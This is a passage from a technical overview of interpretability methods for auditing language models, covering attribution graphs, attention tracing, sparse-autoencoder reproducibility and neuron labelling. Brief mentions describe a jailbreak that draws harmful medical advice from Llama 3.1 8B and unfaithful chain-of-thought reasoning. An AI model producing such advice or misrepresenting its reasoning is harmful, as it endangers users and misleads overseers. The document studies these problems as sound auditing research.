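where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual streams at the two tokens and $W$ is a matrix of learned numbers. The current token is the query side and the earlier one the key side. Exponentiating and normalising the scores, as with logits, gives the weights $A_{ij}$.

If an SAE rewrites each stream as a sum of active features, with strengths $z$ and directions $d$, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

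$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b z_a^{(i)}\, z_b^{(j)}\, (d_a^{\top} W d_b) + \text{terms for the constants and errors}$$

Suppose that "decision word comes next" has strength 2 at the colon, "ZX4" has strength 5 at the postcode, and $d_a^{\top} W d_b$ is 0.3. The pair then adds 2 × 5 × 0.3 = 3 to the postcode's score. Suppose also that nothing else contributes to that score, that the income token scores 1.6, and that the other tokens get negligible weight. The postcode's weight is then $e^3/(e^3 + e^{1.6})$, or about 0.8. So the head attends mostly to the postcode because it gives postcodes a higher score when a decision is due.

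The drawback is the number of terms. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs for one head and one pair of tokens, or 300,000 if the head can look back at 30 tokens. With 200 active features, there are 40,000 for each pair of tokens. A dictionary of a million features has a trillion possible pairs. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that the interesting behaviour is often spread over several heads, so the pairs for any single head might be misleading.

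Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, did this on Claude 3.5 Haiku four months after the original graphs. They rank the pairs for each head by size and read the largest. They also had to work out which heads carried each edge, which was difficult with transcoders because an edge can span many layers. In a model with 16 heads per layer, information passing between two features ten layers apart can go through one head or none at each layer, which gives $17^{10}$, or about two trillion, possible routes. They avoided this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in adjacent layers, so that each edge crosses one attention layer. Edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

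For "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads. One group carries "Aunt" forward onto the "Sally" token by matching first names with the titles before them. The other attends from the second "Aunt" to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from what the second group could match on, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. They had to do this in 3% to 10% of the model's heads. They think other heads compensate when some stop attending, because they needed to change fewer than half as many heads when they froze the rest.

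On the World War II question, the deciding heads attend to "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening these features at option B and adding them at A or C changed the model's answer. This supports the earlier guess, but how the model recognised 1945 as the answer is still only partly known. The "correct answer" features draw on features for 1945 and for the end of the war. Further back, error nodes hide the inputs that come from other tokens.

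In the most convincing case, the features alone would have been misleading. Asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku says yes, and asked whether it is red, it says no. In both graphs the decisive edges start from fairly generic features on the word "banana", which don't clearly explain why the answers differ. The difference comes from the attention heads. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't, and swapping "yellow" for "red" on the query side of these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare, but did not find clear evidence of that.

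These examples cover a few short prompts, and the method still explains attention scores better than attention weights, because a token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. If the income's score in the loan example rose from 1.6 to 3, the postcode's weight would drop from 0.8 to 0.5 even though its own score stayed the same. An auditor can look up the other tokens' scores, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which of them mattered.

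### Replacing attention layers with sparse units

Another approach is to train an interpretable substitute for attention, just as transcoders are substitutes for MLPs. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes an early design, the multitoken transcoder, which gives each feature a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. The weights show which heads a feature relies on, but the original heads still compute the patterns. When Kamath and colleagues tried such substitutes, errors built up over the layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

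*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces the attention heads altogether with a layer called Lorsa. Lorsa has far more heads than the original layer, but only a few are active at each token, and each writes along a single direction. A Lorsa head behaves like an SAE feature that also has an attention pattern. Groups of heads share the weights that compute these patterns, which keeps the layer's size manageable. The paper shows that these weights are not simply a copy of the original layer's, so a Lorsa head may attend to a token for a different reason than the model does.

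Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, combined Lorsa with transcoders to replace both the attention and the MLP in every layer, which they believe nobody had done before. They studied a version of Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program, that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It has 15 layers and gives each of the 64 squares a token. Each of the 30 replacements explained more than 60% of the variance when measured on its own, with the attention replacements scoring lowest in the middle layers. If all 30 ran together, their errors could compound as they did in 18L.

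Lin and colleagues avoid that problem by testing features in the original network. They subtract a feature's contribution, let the rest of the network run normally, and record how the move probabilities and later features change. Because the attention patterns can change too, this captures effects that a graph with frozen attention patterns would miss. The method takes many runs, though, because one position has up to 57,600 candidates to test, with 30 active units per square in each of 30 replacements.

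In the position Lin and colleagues study most closely, White can give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture, at 35.8%. Three attention features carried the information that White's bishop on d3 also controls h7, and cutting the link between the two squares in those features lowered the mating move's probability to 23.4%. Subtracting twice the features' contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but that goes well beyond removing them, so the smaller drop is the fairer measure of their effect. Lin and colleagues attribute the size of that drop to similar features in other layers. They also traced the mating move's low probability to a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2. Removing that feature raised the probability to 90.6%, almost the same as when they took the pawn off the board.

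That explains a decision more completely than most graphs of language models do, but chess is a favourable setting because the number of tokens is fixed and each feature can be checked against the rules. For language, a team at Fudan University has built what it calls complete replacement models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs in which a reader can select an attention unit and see the query and key features, individually and in pairs, that contributed most to its attention. Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* dates the underlying release to April 2026. Most circuit tracing still doesn't use such units. *DifFRACT*, from June 2026, treats attention as constant and leaves the rest to future work.

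Developers could also change the model to make its attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further until most of its attention weights were zero. Graphs of the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer links between tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than graphs of the original to cover 90% of the influence. This helps only if the developer deploys the sparse version, because auditing it reveals little about the original.

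### Features that were switched off

Attribution graphs show only active features, but a model's behavior may depend on a feature being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem when studying why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers some questions about people and declines others. Features for known names or known answers suppress the model's "can't answer" features.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature fires when its input exceeds 1, and any question about a person adds 4 to that input. With an unknown name, such as "Michael Batkin", the feature fires and the model declines to answer. With "Michael Jordan", a feature for known names subtracts 5, so the input falls to −1 and "can't answer" stays off. Because "can't answer" is inactive, the attribution graph for the Jordan question has no node for it and no edge for the −5. The graph shows how the model retrieved a fact about Jordan but not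 what allowed it to answer. If the model invents a fact about somebody it barely knows, the missing edge may be the whole explanation.

Attribution can be calculated for an inactive feature in the same way as for an active one. An auditor who suspects that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph and trace what pushed its input down. It is hard to know which of the tens of millions of inactive features to add. Ameisen and colleagues chose by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name, and considering only features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. On the loan prompt, an auditor might replace ZX4 with another postcode and keep the rest. A feature for "refer to a human reviewer" that fired only with the other postcode would be a good candidate.

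Paired prompts test only the details the auditor thought to vary. If the income suppressed the reviewer feature, changing the postcode would not reactivate it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest a search that needs no hypothesis, in which active features are deleted one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. Haiku's largest cross-layer transcoder has 235 active features per token, so a 30-token prompt has about 7,000 features to delete. That is feasible, but when two features are each enough to suppress a third, deleting either one alone leaves the third inactive, and there are about 25 million pairs to test.

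Studying the connections between features across all prompts does not solve the problem either. Many of those connections are interference, and a natural way to filter them out is to keep only connections between features that are sometimes active together. This would also discard the connections that matter here, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active while the other is.

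### One graph for every token

Anthropic estimates that understanding the circuits in an attribution graph takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* cites about two hours for an experienced person. A model that reasons at length before answering can easily produce 10,000 tokens. At two hours per graph, reading one graph per token would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work.

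The estimate of ten years is probably too low, because graphs get larger as the text gets longer. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the graph for a short factual prompt already has 600 to 5,000 features, and the graph for the 9,000th token can include features at every earlier token.

Computing the graphs takes much less time than reading them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports a minute or two per graph for a 14-billion-parameter model, which comes to 170 to 330 hours of machine time for 10,000 tokens. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports 20 minutes on one high-end GPU for a simple question about an image. At that rate, 10,000 graphs would take about 3,300 hours, but an auditor could spread them over many GPUs.

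An auditor could trace only some of the tokens in a long answer, since most are presumably uninteresting. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs at selected tokens of a model's written reasoning and combines them into one graph per sentence. Tracing even 1% of a 10,000-token answer would take a person 200 hours, or five working weeks, and the auditor has to know where the decision happened. Suppose the loan assistant reasons for 3,000 tokens before it writes "refuse", and the graph for that word leads back to a sentence the assistant wrote early on, "this area is high risk". The trace stops there because the graph treats earlier text as input. Explaining why the model wrote that sentence would take another graph, at a token the auditor may not have selected.

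*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses a classifier instead of a human to read the graphs. It draws a graph for each reasoning step, measures the graph's structural properties, and trains the classifier to predict from them whether the step is correct. This scales to long answers and may be useful for catching errors, but it doesn't explain how the model reached the step.

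### Automated reading

Readers of attribution graphs spend much of their time grouping features, because single features tend to be narrower than the concepts people care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a small commercial language model, for this step. The model describes each feature based on five text examples on which the feature is most active and the words it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and merges or drops groups. On Gemma 2 2B, this cost about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585. At those prices, 10,000 graphs would cost between $500 and $6,000.

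Patel and colleagues compared the pipeline's groups with those that people had made for 15 graphs. They gave a language model a group's description and asked it to pick the group's member out of ten features. It succeeded for 67% of the human groups and 81% to 83% of the automated groups of similar size. That test favours the pipeline, which had sorted the features by the same kind of description. When the model had to recognise texts that activate the group, it scored about 82% for both human and automated groups.

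They also ran 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. The pipeline found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of them. Strengthening these groups raised the probability of the right answer, and suppressing them lowered it. This is a good result, but the structure of the circuit was already known. The graphs were heavily pruned, keeping only the nodes that account for 40% of the influence, while Ameisen and colleagues keep 80% by default. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure. The pipeline does not use where in the prompt a feature is active or which features feed it, and human readers rely on both.

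*ADAG* (2026) automates more of the work by computing the graphs, grouping the features, and having a language model propose and check interpretations. It reproduced the earlier human study of state capitals and found groups of features responsible for a jailbreak that draws harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B. The jailbreak result is closer to what an audit needs because, unlike with the capitals, nobody had worked out the answer beforehand.

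How much human time this saves is unknown, because Patel and colleagues give costs in dollars and no group appears to have published a comparison in hours. Their pipeline is a fixed sequence of requests to a language model, whereas an AI agent could choose its own follow-up experiments. If a person needed only five minutes to check each automated reading (a figure assumed for illustration), checking 10,000 tokens would still take about 830 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

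Patel and colleagues tried to reduce the checking as well. They annotated graphs for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and had a stronger model rate how interesting each graph was. They read the ten highest-rated graphs and found two worth reporting. In one, the model completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers are active although the text has not mentioned water, which suggests that the model was already going to produce a river's name. Because they read only those ten, the experiment gives no estimate of how many interesting graphs the rating missed. An auditor would need that estimate before leaving the other 990 unread.

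## Checking that the explanation describes the model's own mechanism

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may use different steps from the original model because its error terms guarantee the same answer on that prompt. If an auditor concludes from the graph that the postcode caused a refusal, they are making a claim about the original model using evidence from its replacement. To test the claim, the auditor has to change something inside the original model and check whether the result matches the graph's prediction. The graph's parts also need checking. A feature that disappears when someone retrains the dictionary is a weak basis for an explanation, and a component that matters equally for every task is little help in explaining any one of them.

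### The same outputs by a different route

Ameisen and colleagues found a possible mismatch between explanation and mechanism on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which 18L completes with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the Copenhagen chain collapses into features in the first layer that write directly to the layers above, and the reinforcement disappears from the graph.

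The repetition may serve a purpose. In many models, including 18L, the residual stream's norm grows from layer to layer, and each layer rescales the stream before reading it. A concept that an early layer wrote therefore becomes fainter unless later layers write it again. A single CLT feature can do all of this rewriting, which shortens the graph. But if 18L's later layers respond to Copenhagen by strengthening it, the short graph leaves out part of how 18L works. Neither graph can establish whether they do, because the per-layer transcoders, like the CLT, only imitate parts of 18L.

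A lower reconstruction error would not settle it either. Suppose three inputs $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1, and a model combines them in two MLP layers:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(x + y - 1), \qquad b = \text{ReLU}(a + z - 1)$$

The model's first layer computes $a$, which detects whether $x$ and $y$ are both present, and its second layer computes $b$, which detects whether $a$ and $z$ are. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could learn two features in the first layer. One computes $a$ as the model does, and the other computes $\text{ReLU}(x + y + z - 2)$ and writes it directly to the second layer's output. Both layers' outputs would match the model's on all eight combinations of binary inputs, so the reconstruction error would be zero. But when all three inputs are 1, setting $a$ to zero after the first layer changes the model's $b$ to 0 and leaves the CLT's $b$ at 1.

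*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this kind of failure in a toy model that computes Boolean functions by a known mechanism. The cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits, which matched the model's behaviour but hid how the model produced it. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this. In the Copenhagen case, for example, a chain of seven features incurs several times the penalty of one feature that writes to seven layers. An informal account of the work, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, adds preliminary evidence from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. That evidence came from a one-week research sprint, so the toy result is better supported.

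If some of the CLT's paths for 18L are short only because it skips steps that the model takes, part of the CLT's higher replacement score comes from describing the model less accurately.

### Predicting what a change will do

To test the graph, the auditor picks one of its features and uses the graph to predict how weakening that feature would change later features and the answer. The auditor then weakens the feature in the original model and compares the result with the prediction. In the loan example, removing the postcode should shift the balance by 3 and lower the probability of "refuse" from 88% to 27%. Suppose the original model's probability falls only to 60%. The balance has then shifted by about 1.6, roughly half the predicted amount, so the postcode must also reach the answer by a route that the graph lacks or that becomes active when the first is blocked.

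A CLT feature writes to many layers. Adding or subtracting its direction at every layer could count its effect twice, because the model's later layers already respond to changes in earlier ones. Ameisen and colleagues therefore choose a range of layers, compute in advance what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature altered, and hold them at those values. Layers after the range run normally, except that the attention patterns stay frozen.

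Researchers tested the graphs on 20 prompts by removing every feature in each graph in turn and measuring how much each later feature changed relative to its original strength. The average Spearman correlation between the graph's predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so this means the graphs were fairly good at picking out which pairs of features matter most, but it doesn't test whether the predicted sizes were right. The researchers also used absolute values, so the figure doesn't show whether one feature excited or suppressed the other as predicted. In a separate test of influence on the model's output, a feature's total influence over all paths in the graph predicted the damage from removing it better than its direct edges to the output did. Both predicted the damage better than the feature's strength alone.

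Some of the agreement between the graph and the intervention is built in, because with attention frozen, the intervention applies the same fixed weights that were used to compute the graph's direct edges. Ameisen and colleagues write that such edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed". If the graph shows feature A exciting feature B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word, then weakening A and seeing B fall proves almost nothing. Checking whether C and the word's probability also fall is more informative.

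The harder test, Ameisen and colleagues' measure of mechanistic faithfulness, compares how the local replacement model and the original respond to the same disturbance. One layer on, the changes in their internal states had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If $r$ is the length of the predicted change divided by the length of the real one, and $c$ is their cosine similarity, the normalised error is

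$$1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

A copy that predicted no change would have an error of 1. With $c = 0.8$, the lowest possible error is 0.36, reached when the predicted change is 80% as long as the real one. An error of 0.4 is close to that minimum, so after one layer the copy gets the size of the effect roughly right and most of the error comes from its direction. This is only a guide, because the published figures are averages over many disturbances. In the detailed results for 18L, the cosine similarity after one layer ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8.

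The agreement gets much worse many layers later, because errors compound as they do in a full replacement model. The direction of the predicted change drifts gradually, but its size can become catastrophically wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation causes the errors in size, because normalisation in the original model would rescale a large disturbance. The largest dictionaries also predicted direction slightly less accurately, although they had the lowest reconstruction error. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well. Their squared error was smaller after one layer, but errors then accumulated slightly faster in the largest ones.

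The case studies seem to conflict with these numbers because most of their interventions had the expected effect, but they use a lenient test. Researchers usually change a whole group of related features at once, check only whether the effects go in the right direction, and use the range of layers that gives the largest effect. To get a clear result, they also often set features to a negative multiple of their original strength. On one prompt with an invented acronym, reversing a feature that promotes the letter "A" barely affected the answer, and the effect appeared only when the reversal was five times as strong. An auditor can reasonably rely on a graph for the broad course of a decision over a few layers, but the evidence is much weaker for the claim that one named feature in an early layer caused the answer.

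### Comparing with mechanisms already known

Another check is to trace a behaviour that researchers have explained by other means. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=". In the graph, one path estimates the rough size of the sum, while another finds the last digit through a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. The two paths combine to give 95.

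When the researchers reversed the feature for the 6, the last-digit path broke down and the path for size stayed mostly intact, as the graph implied. The model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed the feature for the 9 instead, the model answered 91, where the same reasoning would give 92. The graph correctly predicted which part of the calculation would break, but not what the model would answer.

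Researchers who studied individual neurons in other language models had already described addition as a collection of rough rules that work in parallel. Another group studied how models represent numbers and found components for a number's size and for its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Both accounts fit the graph fairly well, though some important CLT features, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit the second. Neither group could study Haiku, because its weights are private, so their findings agree with the graph only on the type of mechanism.

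The best-studied test case in a small model is GPT-2's ability to complete a range of years with a later year. Researchers had already worked out this circuit by other methods when Dunefsky and colleagues analysed it with transcoders in 2024. Goodfire's replication of circuit tracing covered the same behaviour and found a strange feature that promotes even numbers. The feature could be a quirk of GPT-2 or of the dictionary, and we can't tell which from the attribution graph alone.

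### Training the dictionary twice

Training an SAE from a different random start gives a different dictionary of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random start and paired their features to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, only 30% of the features were shared. For the much smaller Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE, 42% were shared.

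Training more SAEs kept yielding new features. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap between SAEs shrank when Paulo and Belrose used larger dictionaries or allowed more active features, and it grew with longer training. It was higher for SAEs trained with the original penalty on total activation strength than for TopK SAEs. Earlier work on GPT-2 found that over 90% of features recurred across SAEs, but it used smaller dictionaries and the original penalty.

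Many of the features that failed to recur are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a short description predicted well where it would fire. Its assigned match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to fragments of words, often in other languages. A feature may therefore be missing from an SAE only because of the random start.

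The features an auditor would look at first can be even less likely to recur. Delisle and Tan ranked each SAE's features by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they removed that feature alone from the reconstruction. In the five models where the problem was worst, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, on average between 43.5 and 48 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run (47 in GPT-2), compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

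The cause is the dominant direction that massive activations create, the same one that inflates variance explained. An SAE can rebuild a huge activation of size $p$ along this direction with one feature that points the same way. It can also use two features at 60 degrees on either side, each with strength $p$, because their sideways parts cancel. Training a TopK SAE limits the number of active features but doesn't penalize their strength, so it does little to favor the first solution, and different runs learn different sets of slanted features. Removing one of the pair leaves a sideways error of about $0.87p$, which damages the model badly and makes the feature look important. Delisle and Tan tested this in four models by removing only the sideways part of each top feature, which caused 88% to 100% of the damage from removing the whole feature.

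The slanted features make up only about 1% of a dictionary, and the problem is absent or mild in some models. In Google's Gemma 2 models, where the dominant direction holds less of the variance, 87% to 92% of the 50 most important features recurred, compared with 56% in Llama 3.1 8B and 38% in Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested.

### Making features recur

Delisle and Tan tried several remedies based on this explanation. One was a penalty on strength, which should favour the aligned feature in the two-feature example, where the total strength is $2p$ with slanted features and $p$ with an aligned one. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty to a TopK SAE raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred across runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. However, most of the top features were still slanted.

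Their other remedy was to train without the dominant direction, which also reduced reconstruction error. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that recurred from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. For an existing SAE, excluding the 0.7% to 3.9% of features that point partly along the direction from the ranking was nearly as effective. These remedies improve the ranking much more than the dictionary, since only 44% to 68% of all features recurred after removing the direction.

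Better rankings also improved interventions in three of four models. Delisle and Tan tried to use five features from the top 50 to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. Features chosen from the original rankings never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Leaving out the slanted features raised the success rates to 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate was 64% to 65% with or without the correction.

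Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more optimistic account of the features that remain unstable. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and found that a feature of one SAE reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other 95. Roughly half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features mostly responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or word fragments. Deleting the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable features.

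This seems to contradict Delisle and Tan, who also studied GPT-2 and found that the most important features were the least reproducible. Both results can hold, because Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features at random from each group, while Delisle and Tan looked at the top 50. Across their whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan also found a weak tendency for more important features to recur more often. Gerasimov and colleagues also used dictionaries with over five times as many features, trained on 200 times as many tokens.

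Gerasimov and colleagues then examined the directions of the unstable features. If several concepts lie in one plane, an SAE can describe the plane with different pairs of directions, just as a map can use north and east or northeast and southeast. Two runs may then share none of these features and still cover the same plane. They tested this on synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

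In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features approximated those of other runs well, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run worked about as well on others. But the region these features span has an effective dimension about 60% of the residual stream's, or more than 450 dimensions, so two such regions would overlap a good deal by chance. The researchers also caution that the synthetic result does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way. Even if they all do, an auditor can't put a useful label on a region with hundreds of dimensions.

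Gerasimov and colleagues made a more stable SAE by pooling features from several training runs. They removed near-duplicates and built the new SAE from the features most likely to recur. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This method requires training several SAEs instead of one, which is easy for GPT-2 but probably not for a frontier model. With longer training alone, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens, and that share had levelled off.

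### Networks that have learned nothing

If a method finds meaning in a network with random weights, that meaning may come from the text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. Some versions had the model's weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the model or everywhere except the layers that convert tokens to and from activations.

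In many settings, the SAEs for the random networks had scores similar to those for the trained ones, both for reconstruction and for how well short descriptions predicted where a feature fires. The gap narrowed as the models grew. The description scores can be low, though. They were close to chance when Heap and colleagues gave a trained model meaningless input, with new random numbers for every occurrence of a token.

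One possible explanation is that language is itself sparse, since any given word or topic is absent from most text, and that a random network largely preserves this structure. An SAE could then recover real properties of the text without showing what the model computes from them. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to fire on one or a handful of tokens at every depth, whereas features in trained models covered a wider range of tokens in later layers.

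Checking whether features recur between training runs helps with this control, but loss recovered doesn't, because a random network predicts text so badly that inserting a reconstruction can hardly make it worse. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most features no longer reappeared between runs, although the description scores could still be high. An auditor who reports a score for a dictionary could therefore also report that score on a randomised copy of the model and the share of features that reappear when the dictionary is retrained.

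### From one prompt to a task

An explanation of why the assistant refused one loan is more useful if the assistant refuses other loans in the same way, and if the parts the explanation names are specific to loan decisions. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested circuits for these two properties, which they call consistency and specificity. A circuit is a set of model parts responsible for a behaviour. They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, and five models with 2 billion to 4 billion parameters.

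For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much each part of the model affected the answer by comparing the prompt with a slightly altered one that has a different answer. They kept the top 10% of parts for each prompt, and the task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of the prompts. They did this with two estimation methods and at two levels of detail. The parts were either whole attention heads and MLPs (234 to 1,188 per model) or individual MLP neurons (about 229,000 to 350,000 per model).

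The study measured consistency as the share of each prompt's set that belongs to the task's circuit. It measured specificity as the drop in accuracy on a task when that task's circuit is removed, minus the average drop when each of the other five tasks' circuits is removed instead. If a model loses 60 points on addition without the addition circuit and an average of 59 without each of the others, the difference is 1 point, so the addition circuit is hardly specific to addition.

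| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, first method | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency, second method | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, first method | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, second method | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The consistency figures are medians. The coarse circuits recur from prompt to prompt, but mostly because they contain the same general-purpose components. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits had 17 components in common, of which 14 were MLPs and one was an attention head that mainly attends to the start of the text. The neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but very few neurons recur from one prompt to the next.

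Removing a task's circuit usually hurt performance more than removing a random set of parts of the same size and type, which is the customary evidence that a circuit matters. Li and Subramani's results show that this test establishes little, because most of the coarse circuits passed it and would also have passed it for the wrong task. Boolean logic and addition were exceptions. Removing Boolean logic circuits did little more damage than removing random sets. Addition had some coarse parts of its own, and removing them eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

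Changing the estimation method also altered the circuit more than changing the task did. The two methods' coarse circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means no shared parts. The first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

In Li and Subramani's preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, which used Google's released SAEs, feature circuits were as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Sparse features therefore did not offer the best of both levels, even though one feature should stand for one concept wherever it occurs. The test covered only one small model and one set of SAEs. It also doesn't show that attribution graphs are wrong, because each graph is meant to explain only its own prompt. But an auditor who has traced one refusal should not assume that the next one involves the same features, even if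 the model refuses both for apparently the same reason.

### Working from the weights

These checks are necessary because the dictionary is a separate network that imitates the model. Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid this problem by splitting the model's own weights into simpler pieces that add up to the originals, with only a few pieces needed for any one input. An explanation based on these pieces would refer to parts the model actually has. Researchers still have to choose what counts as a simple piece, and the result could depend on that choice. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed the approach among alternatives that had shown initial success "in small-scale settings".

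OpenAI has trained small transformers in which most weights are zero. Each neuron connects to few others, so a person can follow a circuit through the weights without a dictionary of features. As with the version of GPT-2 that researchers retrained to have sparse attention, the findings apply to the sparse model. They apply to a deployed frontier model only if the two models work in the same way, which someone would have to test with interventions on both.

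## Counting the neurons and features that can be given a meaning

Even a circuit that passes every test of mechanism is only a diagram of numbered units. To use it to explain why a model refused a request, an auditor needs a description of what each unit responds to. A large model has millions of units, so researchers use other language models to label most of them and report the share of units with an adequate label. That share depends heavily on what the researchers count as adequate.

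### Scoring a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) tests a neuron's label by how well it predicts the neuron's activations. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 is given text together with the neuron's activations and writes a label describing what makes the neuron fire. GPT-4 then uses only the label to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The label's score is the correlation $\rho$ between the predicted and real activations. If the predictions can be freely rescaled, $\rho^2$ is the share of the variance that the label accounts for, so a label that accounts for half of the variance has a score of about 0.71.

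Suppose a neuron in the loan assistant fires on the postcodes of poor areas, always with the same strength, and GPT-4 labels it "postcodes". A test text of 1,000 tokens contains ten postcodes, two of them in poor areas. The simulation fires on all ten. It is right about the 2 tokens where the neuron fires and about 990 where it doesn't, and it raises 8 false alarms. For yes-or-no lists like these, the correlation is

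$$\rho = \frac{2 \times 990 - 0 \times 8}{\sqrt{2 \times 998 \times 10 \times 990}} \approx 0.45$$

where the 0 counts the firings that the simulation missed. The label accounts for about 20% of the variance.

The same label would score nearly perfectly on easier tests. A person who reads only the passages where the neuron fires will see a postcode every time and conclude that the neuron has one meaning. A judge model that has to tell those passages from random text will almost always succeed, because random text seldom contains a postcode. But the label omits whether the area is poor or rich, which decides the loan.

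### GPT-2 XL in 2023

OpenAI used this method to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of its 2019 language model GPT-2. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, the labels captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were not very interesting.

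A neuron can score low because it has no meaning that someone could state, because the model that labeled it wrote a poor label, or because the model that simulated it did so badly. OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its labels, and when a more capable model wrote them. GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did. The 1.7% is therefore better read as a lower bound on the share of neurons with a meaning that someone could state.

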